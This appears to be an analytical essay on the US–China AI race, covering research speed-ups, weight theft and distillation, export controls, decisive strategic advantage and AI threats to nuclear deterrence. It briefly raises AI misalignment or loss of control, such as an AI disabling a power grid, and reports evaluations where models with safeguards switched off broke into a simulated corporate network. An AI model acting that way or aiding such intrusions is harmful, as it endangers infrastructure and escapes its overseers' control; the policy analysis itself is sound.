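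Military use of AI depends partly on politics. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. China has a comprehensive plan, called military-civil fusion, for moving commercial AI into its armed forces. A government on bad terms with its best AI company could have a smaller lead in military use of AI than in the models themselves.

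### How three months could become 30

Even a lead of three to nine months could upset the balance between great powers if AI speeds up research so much that a few months contain years of progress. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that the gap in capability is what matters, and that a small initial lead could widen rapidly once one side automates AI research.

Suppose the United States leads China by three months, and AI makes research ten times as fast beyond some threshold. The United States crosses the threshold on 1 January, and China, still working at the old pace, crosses it on 1 April. In those three months, the United States does as much research as would have taken 30 months at the old pace. China's research then speeds up tenfold too. If both countries keep to that pace, the United States stays three calendar months ahead, a lead equal to 30 months of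 research at the old pace.

That calculation assumes that AI can speed up all research work, but researchers also need to run experiments, which require chips. Suppose a third of research time is spent waiting for experiments that run no faster than before. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, a task that used to take one month takes 1/3 + (2/3)/10 = 0.4 months. Research is then only 2.5 times as fast overall, and the lead grows to 7.5 months instead of 30.

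| Speed-up from AI | Three-month lead becomes, without a bottleneck | With a third of the work waiting for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 7.5 months |
| 25 times | 75 months | 8.3 months |
| 100 times | 300 months | 8.8 months |

With this bottleneck, the lead cannot exceed nine months, no matter how much thinking speeds up. Buying more chips would not help much in the time available. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, which is only about 25% from one quarter to the next.

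Choosing experiments better could help more. Suppose AI chose them so well that researchers learned just as much from half the computing power. The waiting time would fall from 1/3 to 1/6 of a month, research would be about 4.3 times as fast instead of 2.5, and the three-month lead would grow to about 13 months. The gain would be smaller if the most important experiments were a few huge training runs that nobody could skip.

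A chip shortage also hurts the trailing state more if it has fewer chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. (That is close to the square root of 3.5, the rule of thumb Cotra applied to labour.) If the American laboratory worked at ten times the old pace, the Chinese one would work at about 5.3 times the old pace after crossing the threshold, so the gap would keep growing each month by 4.7 months of old-pace research.

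The lead could also shrink. Suppose progress hits a ceiling after the equivalent of 20 months' research beyond the threshold, because the easy ideas have run out. At the tenfold pace, the leader reaches that ceiling at the end of February. The rival crosses the threshold on 1 April and, if it also works at ten times the old pace, reaches the same ceiling at the end of May, eliminating a lead that had been large for a few months.

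### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

How large the lead could become depends on how much AI accelerates research. METR's investigation at Anthropic produced estimates of a 1.1- to 2.9-fold speedup. If a whole country's research sped up by that much, a three-month lead would now equal about three to nine months of progress at the old pace.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Epoch AI tested whether six models could replace its staff by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own research and publishing work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored above the trend on Epoch's capability index in November, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

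In a letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said that these companies are close to fully automating AI research, and called for the ability to slow automated research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) begin from this letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but treat how much this would accelerate AI capability as a separate question.

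The main arguments against an intelligence explosion apply to that second question. Rendall and colleagues count the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest sceptical papers. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step in a process limits the whole process, and that growing resources usually produce less than proportional gains in intelligence.

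The size of the lead depends mainly on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose a new generation of AI takes four months to build and each generation doubles the research effort available for the next. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the first three take 4, 3 and 2.25 months, and infinitely many would fit into 16 months. If each takes three times as much work, the first three take 4, 6 and 9 months, so progress slows and there is no intelligence explosion. In both cases, a rival three months behind starts out three quarters of a generation behind. By the third generation, the same three months amount to one and a third generations in the first case and a third of a generation in the second.

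So far the evidence supports a speed-up of perhaps two or three times in some of the work. A sustained tenfold speed-up is still a guess, though no longer a wild one, given how quickly the measurements changed during 2026.

### What erodes a lead

The quickest way for a trailing state to catch up is to steal the leader's model weights, which gives it the finished model without doing the research behind it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. Citing earlier RAND work, he warns that the leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a state. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

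But a state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Suppose that in the worked example China steals the best American model at the end of February, when the Americans are 20 months of research past the threshold, measured at the old pace. The two are briefly level, but the Americans then advance at ten times the old pace and the Chinese, with fewer chips, at 5.3 times. The gap is about five months of research a month after the theft and about 28 months after six. The theft gains China roughly half a year, after which it would need to steal again. Delaney also argues, without giving numbers, that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with identical models.

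In *distillation*, the follower trains its model on answers that the leader's model gives to any user, so it doesn't have to break into the leader's systems. It does need access to the model, so the leader can prevent distillation of its best system by keeping that system private. Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking, since the answers come from the leader's own model.

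Published ideas also help rivals catch up. If American researchers succeed on their tenth approach, a rival that reads their paper can skip the nine failures. Competitors can learn from a product announcement alone that something can be done. Staff who change employers take this knowledge with them, including knowledge of failures that nobody publishes. The United States has long gained from this movement. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, and Wang describes many of them going to American laboratories for the pay, the colleagues and the computing power. The flow of experts to the United States is now falling to a very low level, according to the Stanford report that Rogelberg covers.

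Fast following combines all these methods, and it suits a state that expects to stay close behind. It works less well as research accelerates. Suppose a follower needs three months to reproduce a breakthrough. If the leader makes one breakthrough a year, the follower is usually level with the leader, but if the leader makes one every month, the follower is always about three behind.

### What protects a lead

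The lead in chips lasts longest, because export controls protect it and nobody can copy a data centre over a network. Parrack puts the American advantage at several years in computing power, compared with a few months in research. In his example, the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China used half a unit for research and one American project matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

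China's own chipmaking is unlikely to change this by 2027. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that China will probably rely partly on smuggled chips. How well the export controls work therefore depends on how well they are enforced. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which America tightens the controls and acts against distillation, and another in which it does neither and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic stands to gain commercially from such measures, but the trade data offer some support for its argument about enforcement.

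A company can protect its best model by withholding it from the public, which stops distillation, and by restricting who inside the company sees the weights and methods. But it then earns nothing from the model, and researchers who can't talk freely probably work more slowly. Parrack argues that the United States could deliberately slow its frontier research and use the time to secure its laboratories. By his figures, the United States has so many more chips that it could limit its research spending to twice China's and still pull further ahead.

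### A Chinese surprise

It would not take much for China to pull ahead on released models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly ranked above three American flagship models. A large lead would be harder because China starts with about a seventh of the computing power.

China could overtake America by finding a better method. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may waste effort on other designs and be surprised by an American breakthrough. But Chinese researchers have strong reason to save on chips, and may find the better design first if the sceptics are right. Starting from a seven-to-one American lead in computing power, a method that made each chip ten times as effective would give China about 1.4 times America's effective computing power. The advantage would last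 only until American companies copied the method and regained their seven-to-one lead.

China could also narrow the lead by pooling its computing power in a single project. The United States has 72 per cent of the world's computing power in Epoch's figures, but several companies share it. If five companies had equal shares, each would have about 14 per cent of the world total, and a Chinese project with all of China's 10 per cent would be only modestly behind any one of them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had seen no sign of such a merger by August.

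The United States could also give up its lead by mistake. In an essay that Bauschard quotes and disputes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If Washington slowed by five months because it believed it was six months ahead, but its lead was really three, China would end up two months ahead. Accidents could also reduce the lead. Parrack reckons that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

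Suppose China crossed the threshold first, in secret, and had three months at ten times the old pace before the United States followed. China would be 30 months ahead in old-pace research, just as the United States was in the first example. But with Parrack's ratio, the United States would then work at 19 times the old pace against China's ten and would catch up in a little over three months. China's lead would probably end much sooner than an American lead of the same size, and Chinese leaders who understood that would have reason to use it quickly.

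## Whether a lead in AI turns into decisive power

A state that is 30 months ahead in AI research has better software than its rival, but to dominate that rival, it must turn the software into weapons, wealth or control of the rival's computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote that an actor has one only if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that a state can be much more powerful than its opponents and still fall well short of this.

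### Advantages that fall short

A *military edge* means a state could win a war but would suffer sizable losses. Mateusz imagines a United States with this edge over the whole BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and India. It could bargain hard but could not dictate terms. *Economic primacy* means having the biggest economy, which gives a state only limited control over others. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but has never made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

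A *temporary monopoly* lasts until somebody copies the technology. Only the United States had atomic bombs until August 1949, and for some years after that the Soviet Union had few means of delivering its own. The blogger pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war in this period. The idea went no further than a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

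Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so. pimpale combines them, and calls an advantage decisive if a state could stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development, and could plausibly bring itself to do so. The United States of 1948 had no decisive advantage by that test. A rival worried about its survival will probably prefer Bostrom's version, because it can't count on the leader to hold back.

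### The argument in four premises

The case that superintelligence would give one state this much power has four premises:

1. Superintelligence produces radically better weapons or explosive economic growth.
2. The leading state can build and field the results quickly.
3. Rivals cannot copy or counter them in time.
4. The rival's nuclear weapons do not stop the leader.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the first has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each later one has a 70 per cent chance given that those before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24 per cent. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this position the dominance doctrine and note that its supporters also believe the AI's owners will be able to control it.

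Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most forceful case that a lead would be decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, all smarter than the best humans, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. That would be like an army going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. With labour automated too, the economy could grow by tens of per cent a year, and robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

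The political scientist James Fearon takes the other side in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He first objects to assuming that AI may have any ability the laws of physics allow, because the possible threats are then endless and there is no defence against them. He finds it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a coin toss in a private room, so a general who chose a line of attack by tossing a coin would keep it secret at least until the order went out. It also could not test a plan for a war that will happen only once. It could run simulations, but these depend on assumptions that nobody can check, and a misleading forecast might look just like a good one.

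These limits apply to planning wars, but much less to designing a better radar or drone, which engineers can build and measure. The first premise therefore seems sound for individual weapons, though critics whom pimpale cites are right that some weapons would need slow and expensive physical experiments. The premise is weaker when applied to guaranteeing victory in a war.

### From an idea to a fielded force

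Fearon's argument about delay is more damaging. Even if AI works out how to make drone swarms fight very well, people still have to build the factories and settle the production methods, and then the armed forces have to learn to use the swarms. Each step involves thousands of small decisions, made by people who disagree and keep useful information to themselves.

Suppose a new weapon used to take ten years to develop and field: four for research and design, two for testing, three for production and one for training. If AI makes design ten times as fast and halves the time for everything else, the weapon takes 3.4 years. Instant design would save only another five months. A state that reached superintelligence at the end of 2027 would have the weapon in the spring of 2031, and a rival three months behind and equally good at building things would have it that summer.

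Aschenbrenner answers that robots would also do the building. That would greatly shorten the later stages, but people would still have to build the first robot factories at roughly the usual speed. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on politics and organisation than on the AI.

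Cyber operations need no new factories, which makes them the best candidate for a quick advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that drew on a RAND paper by Mitre and Joel Predd, lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as one of the five problems. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy systems that its first cyberattack leaves the victim unable to launch one in return. Claude Mythos Preview has discovered thousands of unknown flaws, which makes at least the ability to find them believable.

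Fearon concedes that if one side could find every enemy intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other side's communications, sensors and targeting, its conventional forces could gain greatly, at least in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he thinks the effect might even be mildly peaceful, since neither could trust its own systems enough to risk a complicated attack. Disabling an army's networks also leaves its forces intact, so the attacker has to follow up with force before the victim repairs them.

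Another of the five problems is a "systemic shift", a slower change in what makes armed forces effective. For example, AI might make targets easier to find than to hide, or favour large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Mitre notes that in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it. So a country with slightly worse AI in every unit could be better off than one with the best AI in a few laboratories.

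Large numbers of cheaper weapons can also beat better ones. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an article about a RAND study, pits 300 superb autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

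- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. Real battles are messier, but the square law explains why a country with the better design could still lose to one with more factories. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which leaves more decisions to junior commanders.

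China could probably turn a given lead in AI into hardware faster than the United States could. It has more industrial robots, and Aschenbrenner observes that it has added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Fearon gives the example of an attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting might let China disable American forces in the western Pacific early on.

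### Copying and countering

According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine expect rivals to fail to copy the leader because a lead in automated AI research is self-reinforcing. The lead may not grow this way if research hits a ceiling or has to wait for slow experiments. pimpale adds that today's AI would probably take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, whereas some theorists in the early 2010s imagined a jump taking hours or weeks. At that slower pace, several projects could be improving rapidly at the same time.

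Aschenbrenner does not think that one state will be far ahead as things stand. He wrote in 2024 that poor security at American laboratories would let China catch up by stealing from them. His case for a decisive American advantage therefore depends on improving that security first.

A rival may be able to blunt the leader's weapons with something much simpler than copies of them. Decoys and mobile launchers make targets harder to find, and a computer with no connection to outside networks is harder to hack. Fearon expects AI to favour the defence on land because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire, though he says defenders need time to adjust. The dangerous period is between the leader's first use of a new capability and the rival's response to it.

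Some capabilities work only until the rival learns of them. pimpale distinguishes these covert capabilities from public ones such as nuclear weapons. A government can threaten others with its missiles and still have them afterwards, but if it reveals a secret way into the rival's command network, the rival closes it. The leader can't easily bargain with such a capability, so it may be tempted to strike while the capability still works.

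Even if the first three premises hold, the argument also needs the fourth, about nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let a state preemptively destroy its rival's nuclear deterrent, while Fearon thinks a well-prepared nuclear force would survive. If Fearon is right, a state could win every other part of the contest and still be unable to invade.

### The Gulf War, the conquistadors and other comparisons

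Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The ground war took 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

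The Gulf War showed that better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth could make a large army nearly helpless without any exotic technology. But the coalition had already built these weapons and trained with them for years. It also spent more than five months moving forces to the region and five weeks bombing before the ground war began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also stopped well short of domination, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another 12 years.

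A short lead may also be too small to give a state decisive military power. If research runs at ten times the old pace, a two-year lead becomes 20 years of military technology, but a three-month lead becomes only two and a half years, about the difference between two versions of the same missile. Turning three months into 20 years would take an 80-fold speed-up, which would be hard to reach because military research requires many physical tests.

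Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion, through hacking, bioweapons, or swarms of small drones that threaten the rival's leaders and their families. Only hacking avoids the problem of production. Bioweapons also fit pimpale's definition poorly, because a government gains little control from a threat it would never carry out.

His more recent example is the Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. This shows that a technological lead can produce very good defences against conventional weapons. But the same interception rate would let through about three of 300 nuclear warheads, which would be a catastrophe.

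The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggest, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the only nation with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. But tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside him, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during those two years. The Aztecs also knew almost nothing about the Spanish and could not harm Spain. If China or the United States fell behind, it would still know a great deal about the other country and could destroy its cities.

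The comparison is better evidence about surprise and allies than about technology. A leading state that could win over its rival's neighbours, or do things its rival had never imagined, would be stronger than its weapons alone would make it. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not recommend seeking such dominance, and they expect rivals to attack the project before it gets that far.

Some of the cases that sceptics cite are weak too. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States was far stronger and failed. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces overthrew the governments within weeks or months but failed to control the countries afterwards. This supports Mateusz's narrower point that destroying an army is much easier than imposing one's values. Mateusz also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have fought off outsiders with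 stone-age technology. That case is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly admits, because industrial countries would gain almost nothing by forcing their way in.

Fearon's examples are less dramatic and probably closer to what a modest lead in AI would do. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. In both wars the technology affected who held disputed territory, but it didn't make any country dominant in its region, let alone the world.

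Leaders may still act on the grander comparisons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would seriously endanger the United States.

### Five ways AGI could shift power

Decisive advantage is an extreme outcome, and AI could change the balance between the United States and China a good deal without it. Stokes's report for CNAS identifies five mechanisms:

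1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over what people around the world read and believe
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. downstream political effects

He argues that all five would work in complicated ways and that turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

Fearon thinks AI-made propaganda is much more likely to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone than to give a government the godlike power to persuade huge majorities of whatever it likes. This division and distrust could hurt the leading state as much as its rival, particularly if the leader is a democracy with open media.

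Loss of control and political effects could weaken the leading state. An AI might disable the leader's own power grid, although one that spreads abroad might hurt the rival just as badly. Political trouble might come from mass unemployment, or from a small group using obedient AIs to seize the government. In discussing the dominance doctrine, Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state that won the race could keep itself stable at home. A government dealing with riots or a coup would have less attention for dominating other states.

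### Outgrowing everyone else

Economic growth could in principle give one state a decisive advantage without a war. OpenAI says in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the extreme case of that idea.

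Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more AI and robots, which produce more output, and the growth rate may rise. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster.

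Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.05 a year. The first initially grows at 10 per cent a year and the second at 5 per cent.

| Year | First country | Second country | First country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |

The first country's output becomes infinite in year ten, so the equation can describe only a limited period. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

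If the United States has 25 per cent of world output and the other countries trade freely among themselves, they act as one larger economy with 75 per cent and grow faster than it does. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. A lead in AI might give the United States that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about 1 to 3, rose eightfold to 8 to 3, America's share would be 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. China could also exceed half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

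No country can make everything it needs, so leaving world trade would be expensive at first. Forethought thinks the leading country might accept that cost, since a fast-growing economy would soon recover.

The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and a superintelligent system might soon be teaching workers in a German factory to build robots, which would leave Germany with both the robots and the skill to make them. To prevent this, Washington would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. The most likely version is an American-led bloc extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

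Such a bloc would also have to stay together. If 51 per cent of the world economy can leave the other 49 behind, a majority within the bloc could later do the same to its partners, and they may anticipate this. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so resources in space could secure an existing lead, but it is less clear whether they could create a dominant position.

This route is also slow by the standards of the 2027 scenarios. If American output grew by 30 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent, the American share would take about five years to rise from a quarter to a half, and another five to reach three quarters. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, but a rival would have about a decade to see the shift happening. Fearon argues that even then, a vastly larger economy would not enable a state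 to invade a country with a secure nuclear force. If China were left with 5 per cent of world output, it would have lost most of its influence abroad but would still be very dangerous to attack.

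## Whether the leading state could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite secure against invasion even without an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they don't make an invasion more feasible.

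North Korea is an imperfect example because it can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, and it survived for half a century before its first nuclear test. Russia may be a better one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed with Nikita Lalwani on the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough.

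Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can keep raising that risk as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage, so a secure second strike strongly protects a government's survival and its home territory but protects a disputed island much less.

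A commentary from LawAI argues that the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it endangers everyone, whoever wins.

To escape this limit, the leading state would have to find and destroy its rival's weapons, stop launch orders from reaching them, shoot them down in flight, or subvert the people who control them. A serious attempt would probably combine several of these methods.

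### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them. But only low-pitched sound travels far under water, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with the noise around them. According to Winter-Levy, they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

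AI could help find a submarine by combining many weak clues, such as faint sounds, small magnetic disturbances and slight surface wakes. Several clues pointing to the same place would be strong evidence, even if each proves little alone. Underwater drones might then follow the submarine.

The submarine's owner can respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their own ships and sensors protect them. Fearon reports a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could move missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

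The attacker needs more time than the defender. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, and watching the whole ocean would take many more. The defender can make decoys much more quickly. Tom Stefanick, in a study cited by Winter-Levy, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

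Defenders have fallen behind before, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet deterrent at once.

If China were the leading state, the search for submarines would matter even more. The United States has no road-mobile launchers, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles driving past their homes, so it relies heavily on its submarines surviving an attack. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to track American submarines. China would have to find every submarine on patrol, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

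### Mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they can move at night and hide under nets or bridges or in tunnels. The trucks are deep inside the rival's territory, and an attacker has to know where all of them are at the same moment.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than to finding submarines. The United States already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of images for training an AI to recognise them. The AI would only need to find a launcher's approximate location, because in most published models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be. Reducing that area by 90 per cent would reduce the number of warheads needed by roughly the same proportion.

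Counter-measures against satellite tracking of mobile launchers are cheap, and many need no advanced technology. The defender can cover more of its roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, though that would be very provocative. It could put up nets and build dummies much faster than the attacker could build a new satellite system.

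But the attacker may not need a new system. Winter-Levy warns that if the United States used better AI on data it already collects, other states might not know that anything had changed. A defender that waited for visible signs of danger could then act too late.

To disarm a rival with many launchers, the attacker would need a very high chance of destroying each one. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 90 per cent.

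| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 100 survives | None of 200 | None of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 13% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

The table also shows when building more launchers helps the defender. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, increasing the number from 100 to 400 makes it very unlikely that the attacker will destroy them all. At 99.99 per cent, the increase makes little difference, and the defender needs a different way of hiding its launchers.

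Real failures would not be independent, because one mistake could affect many launchers. In an extreme case, there is a 99 per cent chance that the tracking system works and the attacker destroys all 100 launchers, and a 1 per cent chance that it fails and all 100 survive. Each launcher still has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, but the chance of destroying them all is 99 per cent. If failures were independent, it would be 37 per cent, but a failed attack would usually leave only one or two launchers instead of 100.

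Correlated failures also make the attacker's estimates less reliable. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has found a way to defeat the tracking system completely, the chance of total success is at most 90 per cent, however well the system has done in tests. The attacker can't measure that 10 per cent, because it doesn't know what the rival's method would be.

One reason for a state to keep several kinds of nuclear force is that a trick or breakthrough that exposes missile trucks probably does not expose submarines. Suppose an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of eliminating all the submarines, the same chance for all the trucks and the same for all the bombers. If the three chances were independent, the attacker would have only a 73 per cent chance of eliminating everything.

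### Cyberattack on command and control

Nuclear forces depend on *command and control*, the people and equipment used to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to the forces. In the United States it includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An AI that broke into enough of a rival's systems might keep it from detecting an attack or delay its orders.

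A delay would not destroy any weapons, so the attacker would have to use the time to hit the launchers and submarines or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken a deterrent, and the hardest to assess.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that AI has become good at breaking into networks. That April, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder target, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported that two OpenAI models beat it every time they finished a run.

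| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer.

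AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which makes its test more useful to a military planner than a test of the public versions, since a government could presumably also use the models without safeguards. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63 per cent of easy challenges and 39 per cent of hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite".

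A nuclear command system is also a very different target from Zero Energy, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as an enterprise network. The most important parts of a nuclear system are *air-gapped*, meaning that nothing connects them to outside networks, so an AI that can move from one computer to the next has no path into them. The attacker may also know little about the software inside, and the people guarding it will be looking for intruders. A rival could see a failed attempt on its nuclear command as the start of a war, whereas a failed attempt on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars.

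The number of tests also matters. By the usual statistical standard, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. To show by the same standard that an attack works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, a state would need about 3,000 consecutive successes. It could run that many trials on a copy of the rival's system, but would not know how closely the copy matched the original.

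Air gaps are not perfect, and some links have to use radio. Fearon thinks states could protect those links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. States can also use several networks with different software, so that one flaw does not affect them all. But finding and fixing the existing flaws in more than 150 systems could take years, so a defender might well not finish in time.

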